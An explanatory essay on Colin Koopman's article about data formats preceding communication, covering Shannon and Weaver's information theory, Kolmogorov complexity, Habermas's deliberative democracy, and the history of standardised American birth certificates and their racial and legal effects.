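# Colin Koopman's "Information before information theory" and the politics of data formats

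## What does Koopman's article argue, and what is information theory about?

*Information before information theory* (2019) is an article by Colin Koopman, a philosopher at the University of Oregon, about the politics of data. It appeared in the journal *New Media & Society* (volume 21, issue 6, pages 1326–1343). Koopman claims that records about people, from birth certificates to social media profiles, have political effects of their own, and that scholars overlook these effects when they treat data only as something people send and receive. He makes the same argument at greater length in his book *How We Became Our Data* (University of Chicago Press, 2019). His University of Oregon faculty page, *Colin Koopman*, lists the article as a "distillation" of the book's contributions to media theory. Unlike the article, the book includes histories of personality psychology and of race in American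 property appraisal. Most of the published criticism concerns the book.

Koopman argues against an assumption he finds across the study of new media, which includes social media, mobile devices and algorithms. Scholars in the field mostly treat the politics of these technologies as a politics of communication, so they ask who gets to speak on a social network, who gets heard and what distorts the exchange. He suspects this is partly because many of them work in communication departments. He grants that communication matters, and that recent studies of algorithms, platforms and protocols have begun to go beyond it. But he thinks those studies still don't question the tie between information and communication, and that they focus mainly on the present.

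Koopman's article begins with information theory, the mathematical theory of how much a telegraph line or any other channel can transmit. Claude Shannon founded it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), and historians of new media often date the information age from that year. They usually group Shannon's theory with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that Norbert Wiener launched at the same time. According to Koopman, both men produced theories of communication and took information itself for granted. He finds the same gap in Jürgen Habermas's theory of democracy, which makes the legitimacy of political decisions depend on free and reasoned discussion. In response, he argues that data formats act on people before anyone communicates anything. He shows how they do this through the history of the standard American birth certificate, which spread between 1903 and 1933.

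A registration form at a doctor's office shows how information, communication and format differ. The name, date of birth and sex that a new patient enters on the form are information, or data. Koopman uses the two words as rough synonyms, partly because the people he studies did not separate them and partly because he thinks nobody can draw the distinction cleanly. Communication happens when the receptionist sends the form to a hospital and someone there reads it. The format is the structure of the form, which somebody decided before the patient arrived. This form has a line for the date of birth but none for religion, separate spaces for a first name and a surname, and two boxes to choose from for sex. In a later article for the journal *Political Theory*, Koopman describes formats as both conceptual and technical, because they "define what can even count as data".

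### Shannon's model and his measure

Shannon worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories on the engineering problem of how to reproduce at one place, exactly or approximately, a message that someone has selected at another. He divided a communication system into five parts. An information source selects a message. A transmitter turns the message into a signal, as a telephone turns sound pressure into electrical current. A channel, such as a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies, carries the signal, and noise may alter it on the way. A receiver reverses what the transmitter did to recover the message, and the destination is the person or thing the message is meant for. If the doctor's office wires the answer about sex to a hospital, the source selects "female" or "male", the transmitter sends one of two pulses, and the receiver turns the pulse back into a word.

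The meaning of a message plays no part in this. Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", because engineers do not know which message someone will send and must design the system for every possible one. He therefore treated any message simply as "one selected from a set of possible messages". The mathematician Warren Weaver, who explained the theory to a wider public in his essay for *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), wrote that information in this technical sense depends less on what you do say than on what you could say. In his example, there are two possible messages, the whole text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". The transmitter can send a 0 for the Bible and a 1 for "Yes", and the choice between them amounts to one unit of information, just as it would if both messages were nonsense.

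Shannon's measure of this quantity, which he called entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible message and the sum runs over all of them. The term −log₂ p is large for a rare message and small for a common one, and H is its average. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Shannon arrived at the formula by requiring three things of any measure of choice. It should change smoothly as the probabilities change; among equally likely messages it should grow with their number; and if someone makes a choice in two stages, the total should be the weighted sum of the stages. He proved that only this formula, up to the choice of unit, satisfies all three. He also remarked that the theory did not need the proof, and that the real justification of the definition lay in what one could do with it.

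Applied to the question about sex on the doctor's form, the formula gives these results:

| Permitted answers | Probabilities | Calculation | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |
| Two | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 × (0.5 × 1) | 1 bit |
| Three | 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 | 2 × (0.495 × 1.0145) + 0.01 × 6.644 | about 1.07 bits |

A form with one permitted answer transmits no information, because the hospital knows in advance what it will show. Two equally likely answers give one bit. The third row adds a box that one patient in a hundred ticks, and we can use Shannon's rule about stages to calculate the total. The first stage settles whether the patient ticks the rare box or one of the common ones, which is worth about 0.08 bits. In the other 99 cases out of a hundred, a second stage settles which common box the patient ticks. This even choice is worth one bit, so it adds 0.99 bits on average,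 for a total of 1.07 bits.

The new box therefore adds about seven hundredths of a bit per form for an engineer, but it may determine whether the form contains a true answer at all for the patient who ticks it. H barely reflects that difference because it is an average, in which a rare answer counts for little. Every row of the table also starts from a list of permitted answers that someone has already fixed. An answer missing from the list has no probability and no term in the sum, and a patient who would have given it either ticks another box or leaves the question blank. No value of H can show who drew up the list or what it does to the people who have to use it. Shannon made no mistake in starting from a fixed list, since an engineer has to know the possible messages before designing anything to carry them. Koopman allows that neglecting these questions may be benign in a theory of engineering,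 but he objects to later readers taking the theory for an account of information as such.

### How good is the evidence?

Koopman calls the name "information theory" a misnomer. He first cites the titles of Shannon's 1948 paper, which refers to a theory of communication, and Wiener's book of the same year, *Cybernetics: Or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*. He also quotes Shannon's remark a few years later at the Macy conferences, a series of interdisciplinary meetings on cybernetics, that his model "was formed precisely to work with the problem of communication". The opening sentence of the 1948 paper supports this, since it mentions a growing interest in "a general theory of communication". In a recollection that Koopman does not use, the engineer Robert Fano said that neither he nor Shannon liked the term "information theory", because people took it to mean a theory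 about information: "It's the transmission of information, not information." The remark appears in *TMI*, a chapter of *A Mind at Play* (2017), Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon.

Some passages in Shannon's 1948 paper are harder to read as being about communication. Shannon illustrates the bit with a relay, a switch with two stable positions, which he says can store one bit. He defends the use of logarithms partly by saying that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, and he expected part of the theory to be useful for computing machines as well as telephone exchanges. A punched card can store information without transmitting it to anyone. One can reply that storage is transmission from an earlier time to a later one, but that makes "communication" a very broad term. Koopman's main point holds either way, because nobody can calculate the capacity of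 a punched card until someone has decided where the holes can go.

Koopman also cites "The Bandwagon", a one-page editorial that Shannon published in 1956, when researchers in many fields had taken up his ideas. A. Michael Noll recalls in *Claude E. Shannon* that "all sorts of fields" adopted Shannon's diagram of a communication system, although its application to them was unclear. Koopman takes the phrase "a technical tool for the communication engineer" from the editorial and reads it as a statement of the theory's intended use. In the original, Shannon says that the theory *started* as such a tool and had since received extraordinary publicity. He warns that its basic results point in a very specific direction that is not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences. But he also believes that many of its concepts "will prove useful in these other fields", provided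 that people do the slow work of forming and testing hypotheses. The editorial is therefore good evidence of the theory's origins and of Shannon's impatience with loose borrowing, but weaker evidence that he thought the theory could never be about anything except communication.

Koopman also uses Weaver's essay to respond to critics who have long complained that Shannon stripped meaning out of information. Koopman thinks this complaint misses the real limitation, because a theory of communication could include meaning. Weaver had separated three levels of problem: how accurately a system transmits symbols, how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning, and how effectively the meaning changes the receiver's conduct. Shannon's mathematics applies directly to the first. Koopman quotes Weaver as conceding that the other two "will require additions" to Shannon's model, but he omits the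 second half of the sentence, where Weaver says that the five-part diagram probably needs "minor additions, and no real revision". Weaver suggested adding a "semantic receiver", which decodes the message a second time for its meaning, and a source of "semantic noise", which distorts what the sender meant.

The missing half of the sentence supports Koopman's argument. If adding two boxes to the diagram is enough to deal with meaning, then a theory that includes meaning is still about senders and receivers, and it still begins after someone has fixed the possible messages. Weaver's use of the word "communication" helps Koopman less. Weaver stretched it to cover "all of the procedures by which one mind may affect another" and, if need be, the effect of one machine on another. Much of what data does to people would then count as communication, including some of what Koopman wants to distinguish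 from it. The two can still be distinguished by whom the data affects. Weaver's third level concerns the receiver's conduct, whereas Koopman is mainly interested in the person the record describes, who may be neither the sender nor the receiver, as with a newborn who has a birth certificate.

The case is weaker for Wiener. Koopman quotes him from *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular account of cybernetics first published in 1950, where Wiener calls information a "content of what is exchanged" and holds that one can understand society only by studying its messages and its means of communication. Yet the subtitle of *Cybernetics* puts control before communication, and control is about what a message makes an animal or a machine do, which is closer to Koopman's subject than anything in Shannon. Koopman can answer that control in cybernetics works through messages, so Wiener is still a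 theorist of communication. But Wiener remains a poor example of someone who cared only about getting a message from one place to another.

Part of the dispute is about the word "information". Koopman uses it for recorded items, such as the date of birth on the form, while Shannon uses it for a quantity that belongs to a whole set of possible messages. A theory of the quantity is therefore not a theory of the items, and Weaver warned readers in 1949 that the technical sense "must not be confused with its ordinary usage". Koopman's more substantial claim is that Shannon and Wiener inherited, rather than invented, data that people could detach from its context and meaning. He argues that they had lived among such data for decades, in everyday paperwork, and built a theory for moving it around. Titles and definitions cannot prove this historical claim.

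### A theory of information without a sender

Koopman heads this part of his article "Information theory is really communication theory". This is a fair description of Shannon's theory, but not of every mathematical theory of information. The clearest exception is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the file and then halts. This definition involves no sender, receiver or probabilities. If a file lists the answers of a million patients and every answer is "F", a very short program can print it, so its complexity is low. If the answers follow no pattern, no program will be much shorter than the list, so its complexity is high.

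*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) compares the two theories. Shannon's measure depends on the source rather than the individual message, while Kolmogorov's depends only on the individual object. A source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however complex the messages are. In Weaver's example, choosing between the Bible and "Yes" takes one bit, but a program that prints the Bible has to be long. Kolmogorov thought that Shannon's definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubted that anyone could apply it to the information in a novel. Grünwald and Vitányi agree with Koopman that Shannon's notion concerns only communication, and they present Kolmogorov's as an attempt to fill the gap it left. The two measures are still closely related, since Kolmogorov complexity, averaged over everything a source might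 produce, equals Shannon's entropy apart from a small correction.

This is compatible with Koopman's history, which requires only the narrower claim that Shannon and Wiener, from whom media scholars date the information age, were theorists of communication. His diagnosis is harder to defend, because Kolmogorov complexity has nothing to do with sending messages and yet is just as little use for thinking about the boxes on a form. Someone who calculates the complexity of a million patient records begins with the finished file, after the form has already sorted every patient into one of the permitted answers. If a theory without senders and receivers also leaves out formats, the focus on communication cannot be the whole reason Shannon's theory does. A likelier reason is that both theories measure the amount of information, which requires accepting somebody else's decision about what counts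 as a possible message or a complete file.

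## Why would a theory of communication miss the politics of data?

Koopman's central argument is that if some data exist before anyone communicates them, and if those data can have serious political or ethical consequences, then a theory of communication that takes the data as given cannot address those consequences. Koopman points out in a note that the word "data" comes from the Latin for "what is given".

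The consequences have to come from the data themselves, because a theory of communication could deal with any harm that bad communication causes. Koopman needs to claim only that people can suffer harm even when communication goes perfectly. Communication can still play a part in the harm. A birth certificate does little to anyone while it lies in a drawer, and many of its effects begin when an official asks to see it. Koopman's book gives the example of identity theft, which Corey McCall takes up in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, a set of four commentaries on the book with Koopman's replies. A thief can use a stolen Social Security number because it reaches the bank intact, and clearer communication would only help the thief. Whether formats have harmed people in this way is a historical question, and Koopman's main evidence in the article is the birth certificate.

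### Can data exist without communication?

One objection Koopman considers to his first premise is that any data a machine can read are communicable by nature, since one machine can always pass them to another. A theory of communication would then cover all data. He suggests that the idea may go back to Wiener's cybernetics, which on one recent reading treats information as instructions for another machine to carry out. A short response on the blog inkdroid, to the article rather than the book, describes a similar doubt that doesn't involve machines. It recounts a pragmatist's initial scepticism that there could be information "absent people communicating", although the blog's author ended up finding the argument compelling.

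Koopman replies that an abacus stores numbers but cannot communicate them. To make a machine communicate, people have to do a great deal of work beyond designing its data format. He bases this on the principle that nothing can contain all the rules for its own application or copying. He argues that DNA is no exception, because later research in genetics has shown the idea that it copies itself to be a fantasy. He also anticipates the objection that an abacus communicates to the person who looks at it. He thinks this only redefines the word, because if visible beads count as communication, so does every physical state of affairs, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

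Engineers use "communication" in roughly the way Koopman rejects, and with good reason. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, a standard textbook, lists a disk drive as a communication channel alongside a telephone line and the radio link to a spacecraft. The disk drive differs only in that we read the file later, in the same place. *Codes for Digital Recorders* (Immink, Siegel and Wolf, 1998) also treats storage as a special case of communication, and quotes the mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp's remark that computer memories "transmit information from now to then".

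This usage allows engineers to calculate things. A magnetic patch on a disk can flip by itself, much as noise can alter a signal on a telephone line. MacKay imagines a very bad disk that flips one bit in ten. If we write every bit three times and take a majority vote when we read it, we get the wrong answer only when at least two of the three copies have flipped. The probability of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

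so the error rate falls from 10% to about 3%, at the cost of three times the space. The calculation is the same for a radio operator who sends every bit three times. According to Garani and Vasić (2023), in *Channels Engineering in Magnetic Recording*, information theory has significantly shaped how engineers design the reading and writing of magnetic disks.

The engineers' definition also doesn't cover every physical state of affairs. A channel needs a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and probabilities that connect them. A pebble on a beach has none of these until somebody decides to use it as a signal. An abacus has them when a shopkeeper sets it to 352 in the evening and reads it the next morning. A child who knocks a bead during the night adds noise. So the abacus is a poor example for Koopman, and his charge that the wide definition is empty does not work against engineers.

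Two points in his reply are still sound. The number on the abacus does not communicate itself, since the shopkeeper has to set the beads, read them and remember what they stand for. The builder also gave the abacus a format before it held any number. If it has three rods and each stands for one digit, it can hold any whole number from 0 to 999 but not a customer's name. Koopman would be safer saying that formats, rather than data, come before communication. That premise is enough for his argument, because theorists can take formats for granted as easily as data.

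Engineers do pay some attention to formats. Immink and colleagues survey codes that restrict which sequences of bits a recorder may write, so that the drive can detect them reliably. But they judge such a code by how much data a disk can hold with it and how reliably the drive can read that data back. Koopman thinks Habermas's theory of democracy is similarly limited.

### What does Habermas's theory demand?

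Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a German philosopher and one of the main theorists of deliberative democracy, the view that ties legitimacy to public discussion. His theory starts from what he called communicative action, in which people coordinate their behaviour by reaching an understanding. Fuchs (2026) explains in *Reason and Communication* that someone who speaks in this way implicitly claims that the statement is true, sincere, understandable and right by the relevant norms. Listeners can challenge any of these claims.

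Under Habermas's discourse principle, norms can claim validity only if they "could meet with the agreement of all those concerned" as participants in a practical discourse (Habermas 1998). Those concerned include everyone a norm affects, even people who are absent when others adopt it. The test is whether they *could* all agree, so a majority vote does not settle the matter. As participants in a discussion, they must also agree for reasons rather than out of fear or for money.

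*Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the book Koopman discusses, describes this kind of discussion as an attempt to settle disputed claims under conditions that permit "the free processing of topics and contributions, information and reasons" in public. Roughly, nobody may keep a subject off the agenda or prevent others from speaking, the relevant facts have to be available, and the better argument should prevail.

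Koopman focuses on the word "information" in this definition, objecting that Habermas never explains what information has to be like for people to process it freely, how it came to have its format or whom that format burdens. Formats shape a discussion before it starts, but Koopman argues that the theory can be used to criticise a format only for distorting communication. If a format does harm in some other way, the theory gives no grounds for objecting to it. Someone who applies the theory will even endorse the format, because deliberative democracy is meant to encourage information that people can exchange without distortion. Koopman concludes that a democracy run on these lines could only "innocently reproduce" the politics of its formats.

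A form that everyone can answer truthfully is a better example of this than the doctor's form with two boxes for sex. A patient whose true answer is missing from the doctor's form cannot communicate it, and a follower of Habermas can object to that. In the symposium on his book, Koopman describes how American property appraisal required a racial code for every house. Officials could record and understand the codes. Professionals then followed their manuals and denied government-subsidised mortgages to Black families while approving them for middle-class white families.

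Koopman objects that participants in a Habermasian discussion start with information that someone else has formatted. This differs from the familiar complaint that Habermas is a formalist, who says how people should argue but not what they should conclude. On that complaint, a discussion could follow all his rules and still produce a bad result. Koopman does not find this formalism harmful. He thinks followers of Habermas could add local rules about the content of a discussion, just as Weaver thought engineers could add meaning to Shannon's model. Such rules would not answer Koopman's objection, because someone else would still have formatted the information.

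### Is the discourse principle really blind to formats?

Koopman's criticism confuses the conditions of a good discussion with its subject matter. "Free processing" describes the conditions. The subject can be any norm that affects people, whether or not it concerns communication. A law that allows a factory to poison a river may leave everyone free to speak, but it still fails the discourse principle if the people downstream could not reasonably accept it. The rule that an appraiser must record race and use it to grade a neighbourhood is also a norm, and the families who lost mortgages because of it had good reason to reject it. One can therefore use Habermas's theory to criticise a format that communicates well.

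The comparison with Shannon also fails here. An engineer fixes the set of possible messages in advance, and nobody can then send one from outside it, whereas anyone in a discussion of the kind Habermas describes may ask why the form has only two boxes. Koopman is right, though, that both Shannon and Habermas were more concerned with a process than with the content passing through it, and he says he knows of no sustained earlier discussion of the connection between their theories.

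Koopman could fall back on a more modest claim. People can object only to what they notice, and they seldom notice formats. When they discuss one, they may rely on statistics already sorted by other formats, and a lifetime of filling in forms may have influenced what they find acceptable. Lorenzini's review *How we became our data* (2020) quotes a strong version of this claim from Koopman's book, that treating information purely as a matter of communication is "bound to leave intact" the formats that communication presupposes.

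The strong version does not follow. Every discussion takes some formats for granted, but that doesn't mean there is a format that no discussion can examine. Every definition in a dictionary uses words it leaves undefined, but the dictionary can define each of them elsewhere. Citizens can likewise question the census categories in one debate and rely on them in another. The criticism still applies to how people use the theory. Someone who looks only for silenced speakers and distorted debates will probably not think to examine the form, even though nothing in the discourse principle prevents it.

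### Money and administrative power

Habermas had also written about harm that does not start with speech. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguished the "lifeworld", the background of language, culture and relationships that allows people to understand each other, from the "system", which consists of the economy and the state administration. *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, the last part of that work, describes how money and power replace language in coordinating what people do. A buyer and a seller can settle on a price without sharing any values, and an official can apply a rule without persuading each person it affects.

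Habermas thought this was harmful only when money and power took over activities that depend on mutual understanding, such as bringing up children, passing on a culture or holding a community together. He called this takeover the colonisation of the lifeworld.

Habermas's model case in 1981 was welfare law, which comes close to Koopman's subject. *The Colonization Thesis* (Jütten 2011) quotes his discussion of an old person who needs care. The need is part of a particular life, but the authorities have to subject it to "violent abstraction" so that it "can be dealt with administratively". From the conditions the law defines, they select the needs a bureaucracy can handle. Habermas thought that making care an individual legal entitlement could burden old people's self-image and their relations with spouses, friends and neighbours. He was describing how official categories change the people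 they classify, even if nobody lies to them or prevents them from speaking. Koopman's article cites only *Between Facts and Norms* and does not discuss this earlier account.

Koopman could still answer that Habermas measured the harm by its effect on communication. Habermas defined it as a "pathological de-formation of the communicative infrastructure of the lifeworld". Under this definition, a record that left families, schools and neighbourhoods able to talk as before would not count as harmful, whatever else it did to people. Habermas's treatment of paid work suggests how much the definition leaves out. He argued that higher living standards and social security had made the role of employee bearable, and he no longer regarded it as a main source of this kind of harm.

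Jütten criticises Habermas for a related reason. A malfunction in society does not by itself wrong anybody, so Habermas has to explain what is wrong with colonisation for the people who undergo it. Jütten proposes that it disappoints their legitimate expectations. With this amendment, one could object to a format that disappoints people without disturbing any conversation. The amendment is less useful against the formats Koopman most wants to question, such as birth certificates, because people have come to expect them and hardly anyone today is disappointed to have one.

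Habermas later gave up the claim that welfare law necessarily takes away freedom while providing it. Jütten quotes the standard that replaced this claim in *Between Facts and Norms*, the book Koopman criticises. Under that standard, welfare policy is paternalistic if it is "insensitive to the freedom-restricting side effects" of the state's help. This covers what people are free to do as well as what they can say. A benefits form could therefore fail the test if claimants had to live in a certain way to fit its categories, even if communication through it were perfect.

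Fuchs, writing in the month of Habermas's death, applies the idea of colonisation to internet platforms. He mentions bots, targeted advertising, AI-generated communication and algorithms that determine people's reputations. Most of the harms he has in mind concern who gets seen and believed online and how the public forms opinions. These harms matter, but they belong to the politics of communication, which Koopman thinks already gets most of the attention. Fuchs also quotes a late remark by Habermas about the "commodification of lifeworld contexts". That idea could extend beyond communication, because a company can turn friendships into saleable data without distorting anything the friends say to each other.

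### Can deliberation be the remedy?

Communication may help people replace a harmful format even if a theory of communication does not help them discover it. Citizens can discuss which boxes a form should have and what officials may do with the answers. They also need a reason to prefer one form to another, and the discourse principle lets them test a form by whether everyone it affects could accept it. Koopman's own method, genealogy, traces the accidents of history behind a present practice so that people can question it, but it does not supply such a test. Lorenzini, who admires the book, writes that genealogy is a form of critique "not because it tells us what is right or wrong" but because it shows that our present limits are contingent.

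The political theorist Jennifer Forestal discusses Koopman's treatment of deliberative democracy in Syndicate's symposium on the book. She agrees that democratic theorists should ask how information gets its format and what burdens the format carries. But she points out that Iris Marion Young, Lynn Sanders, and Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton had for years raised similar questions by criticising how restrictive "rational deliberation" can be. These critics anticipate only part of Koopman's argument, because they are concerned with the terms on which people may join a discussion, while he is also concerned with records that harm people who have no trouble taking part.

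Forestal adds that democracy can be understood as a way of life made up of social habits and attitudes, as well as through deliberation. She associates this tradition with the American philosopher John Dewey. On this view, formats depend on many people's cooperation. Her examples from Koopman's book include the women who volunteered to help register births and a future estate agent who learned racial appraisal from a manual. University departments, too, evaluate students and job applicants with forms they did not design. She therefore wants critics to address the people who use formats every day as well as the experts who create them.

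Koopman accepts much of this. He endorses Dewey's broad approach to studying democracy but rejects his view of democratic communication "as a cure for all ills". He agrees that ordinary users are complicit and says this may be the greatest challenge in the politics of data. He does not respond to the point about Young and the other critics. His main disagreement is with Forestal's suggestion that formats appeal to democratic citizens because they impose the same restrictions on everybody. He replies that uniform formats can increase inequality. In property appraisal, for example, officials could favour some neighbourhoods over others precisely because every house had to have a racial code.

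Koopman also hopes that attention to formats will make the politics of data easier to influence than attention to algorithms has. People who cannot write software can still explain how they would change, for example, the gender menu on a registration form. He admits that this shows only that change is possible. The example also gives deliberation a larger role than his criticism of Habermas suggests, since people who want a different menu usually have to persuade whoever controls it.

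## How did birth certificates format people before 1948?

Koopman says there is a consensus among historians of new media that the information age began in 1948. He names four writers as its clearest representatives: N. Katherine Hayles in new media theory, Friedrich Kittler in media archaeology, John Durham Peters in the history of communication and Donna Haraway in science and technology studies. He says the consensus emerged over the previous decade, but the works he cites first appeared between 1985 and 1999. They are better evidence that the view has had influential supporters than that most scholars still held it in 2019.

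Koopman answers with the history of the standard birth certificate. This history can show that standardised personal data came before information theory, but not that such data influenced Shannon. The article doesn't trace a connection between registrars' offices and Bell Labs.

### From patchwork to standard form

Americans had recorded births since colonial times, mainly to settle legal questions such as inheritance. Massachusetts passed the first state registration law in 1842, and six other states had similar laws by 1851, but officials rarely enforced them. As late as 1900, no two states used the same form, according to the University of Oregon's online exhibit *Birth Certificate Standardization*. Some offices entered births in a ledger, which could hold many names but made it hard to find a particular one.

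Congress made the Census Bureau permanent in 1902. The next year, the Bureau and the American Public Health Association published a standard certificate and a model law for the states to adopt. Koopman's article starts the history with these events. *Standard Forms of Power* (Koopman, Sheehey and colleagues, 2018), a more detailed account, dates the first standard certificate to 1900 and attributes its later spread to the model law. The certificate had spaces for 33 items. A doctor or midwife took the completed form to a local registrar, who checked it and sent the originals to a state office every month. The designers also planned how the forms would be shelved. Each form measured 6 by 8 inches, and 500 of them made a volume about two inches thick.

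In 1908 the Census Bureau gave three reasons for registering births: population statistics, public health and legal rights. Health officials could not calculate infant mortality without knowing the number of births, and heirs needed proof of their parentage. Inspectors could not enforce a minimum working age without proof of a child's age. The historian Susan Pearson argues on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog that child labour laws spread birth registration and helped make the certificate the foundation of individual identity in the United States. After Congress created Social Security in 1935, its administrators regarded a birth certificate as the ideal proof for claiming a pension, although many applicants had none.

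Births were harder to register than deaths. Nobody could legally bury a body without a permit, which an official issued only after registering the death, but parents could take an unregistered baby home. In 1915 Cressy Wilbur, who had just stepped down as the Census Bureau's chief statistician for births and deaths, estimated that only about half of American births were on record.

In 1913 the Children's Bureau, a federal agency under Julia Lathrop, began to measure how many births went unregistered. Volunteers from women's clubs went from house to house, filled in certificates for the babies they found and compared them with the local registrar's files. By 1915, Koopman and colleagues report, 222 committees in 24 states had recorded 12,865 babies, of whom 3,415, or 27%, had not been registered. The volunteers chose their own neighbourhoods, so this is not a national estimate. The Census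 Bureau took over the tests in 1917. In *The Depth Conditions of Possibility*, a review of Koopman's book, Erkan (2020) notes that the Census Bureau gave no credit to Lathrop, her colleague Etta Goodwin or the volunteers.

### The 90% figure

The Census Bureau admitted a state to its Birth Registration Area once a test showed that the state registered at least 90% of births. The area began in 1915 with ten states and the District of Columbia, and it included every state once Texas joined in 1933. Koopman writes that every state could by then demonstrate that it met the standard. All of them had been admitted, but the tests were poor.

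Eriksson, Niemesh and Thomasson (2017), in *Revising Infant Mortality Rates for the Early 20th Century United States*, explain why. Early testers took names from postmasters, newspapers and church records, then checked whether those babies had certificates. Educated urban families were more likely both to appear in these sources and to register their children. One postmaster's list matched the register perfectly because the postmaster had copied it from the registrar. Later testers mailed cards to households, but poorer and less educated families were less likely to return them. The Bureau seldom retested a state after admitting it, and it expelled only two, Rhode Island and South Carolina, which it soon readmitted.

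The first good national test of birth registration came with the 1940 census. Census takers filled in a card for every baby born in the previous four months, and the Census Bureau searched the state files for matching certificates. It repeated the test in 1950. The table combines figures from Eriksson and colleagues with figures from *Birth Registration Completeness* (1952), by the government statisticians Shapiro and Schachter.

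| Births | Registered in 1940 | Registered in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | 97.8% |
| White | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| Black | 82.0% | 93.6% |
| In hospital | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Outside hospital | 86.1% | 88.1% |
| South Carolina | 77.6% | 89.5% |
| Arkansas | 75.9% | 88.1% |

In 1940, sixteen states still registered fewer than 90% of births, seven years after the last state had supposedly passed that mark. The racial gap in registration came largely from where mothers gave birth, since hospitals filed certificates reliably and Black mothers in the rural South mostly gave birth at home. Native Americans had the lowest registration rate in 1950, at 85%. So by Koopman's end date, the standard form had reached every state, but many births still went unregistered.

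The missing births also distorted the infant mortality figures that reformers had wanted. The infant mortality rate is infant deaths divided by registered births. If 1,000 babies are born and 100 die, the true rate is 10%, but if registrars have recorded only 800 of the births, the published rate is 100/800, or 12.5%. Eriksson and colleagues re-estimated births from later censuses and put the mortality of Black infants in 1915 at 11.1%, against a published figure of 18.9%. Between 1915 and 1940, the published rate fell by 11.2 percentage points and theirs fell by 4.9, so by their estimates more than half of the apparent decline came from more complete birth registration.

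### What the boxes did

The certificate fixed one legal name for each child, with a given and a family part, which the holder could change only by a legal act. Koopman points out that not everybody had such a name when the form was introduced. A fixed name helped people claim an inheritance or a pension, because a clerk could match them to a record, but it left less room for other naming customs. His book, *How We Became Our Data*, cites James Scott's argument that states replace complicated local customs, including naming, with a standard grid that officials can monitor. Officials were already putting pressure on names before the standard certificate. In 1899 the federal agent at the Mescalero Apache reservation reported that the agent had forced people there to adopt white naming practices three years earlier.

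Someone else also answered the question about sex, before the child could have a say, and the answer carried over into later documents. As with the doctor's form, none of the permitted answers was true for some people. The states issue birth certificates, so they also decide which sex markers to offer and whether the holder may change one later.

The space for the parents' colour or race did the most obvious harm. In 1936 Cyril Sunseri asked a New Orleans court to annul his marriage to Verna Cassagne, on the grounds that she was not white and that Louisiana banned interracial marriage. Friends and relatives testified that people in the city had always considered her white. Her birth certificate and older family records contradicted this testimony, and the courts annulled the marriage. In Virginia the state registrar, Walter Plecker, used old records to reclassify families who identified as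 white or Indian. He attached warnings to their certificates, and some white schools turned their children away.

These cases also show that the format's effects depended on segregation laws and officials like Plecker, who decided which answers counted and what followed from them. The race field was a blank line rather than a set of boxes, and midwives in Virginia sometimes wrote "brunette" or "blond" on it. Federal agents on reservations used the same line to record fractions of Indian ancestry, which had no space of their own on the form. The federal model certificate moved race to a confidential section in 1968, though some states kept printing it for decades.

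Koopman also lists the parents' occupation, but this is his weakest example because he names no consequence for the holder. Whether the child was legitimate is a stronger example, though he leaves that field out of the article. By 1921 a health official in Illinois was listing proof of legitimacy among the legal uses of a birth certificate, along with claims to property.

### The cost of having no certificate

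In the nineteenth century, Americans rarely used birth certificates to prove who they were, so lacking one mattered little. An employer who insisted on one would have turned away most applicants. Koopman argues that being undocumented became a serious burden only once there was a system that officials could expect to cover everyone.

Evidence from the Second World War supports Koopman's argument. Shapiro and Schachter recall that people suddenly needed birth certificates for jobs in the defence industry, babies' ration books and servicemen's family allowances. A worker aged 27 in 1942 was born in 1915, when only ten states had passed even the Census Bureau's lenient test. Black workers were less likely than white workers to have a certificate, and some employers used the requirement to screen them out. As registration became closer to universal, it became easier to demand a certificate and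 worse to be one of the few people without one.

The United States still has no central register of births. *The Consequences of Ending Birthright Citizenship* (2025) explains that a certificate from a state or local government is therefore enough to prove citizenship for federal documents and benefits. This works only while the law makes virtually everyone born in the country a citizen. Without that rule, the same form would prove much less. Remus (2023) reports in *Caught Between Sovereigns* that as many as 7% of US citizens have no access to documents that prove their citizenship. Some have a state birth certificate that federal agencies refuse to accept.

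### Does data make people or describe them?

Koopman concludes that our data partly constitute us, and calls us "informational persons". He contrasts this with John Cheney-Lippold's *We Are Data* (2017), a book about the identities that algorithms assign to people. Despite his title, Cheney-Lippold writes that "we are ourselves, plus layers upon additional layers" of such identities. For Koopman, the identities we get from data are true aspects of the self rather than layers on top of it. Erkan points out that Koopman does not mean we are nothing but our data.

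The difference matters most when a record is wrong. If a clerk writes 1912 instead of 1910 as a child's birth year, the mistake may keep her out of work for two more years, but it doesn't change her age, which doesn't depend on the certificate. Registering a name, by contrast, helps make it the child's legal name. Cassagne's case falls in between. Louisiana's law was about ancestry, and her certificate was only evidence of that. But no scientific test could have settled her race, and once the courts had accepted the documents, she had legally never been Sunseri's wife. "Layer" seems too weak a word for a record that can have that legal effect.

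Koopman also says that data affects who we can take ourselves to be, but birth certificates are much weaker evidence for this claim. The Native families whom Plecker reclassified rejected his view of them. They collected documents and testimony against it, and the campaign for recognition of their tribes lasted into the twenty-first century. Their experience fits Cheney-Lippold's picture better, since they kept their own sense of who they were despite the official label. So the history supports Koopman on people's legal and social standing, but not yet on how they understand themselves. Classification may have had a deeper effect on people who never questioned it, but finding out would require letters, diaries or interviews, because the forms do not record what anyone thought of them.

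### Is a Facebook profile like a birth certificate?

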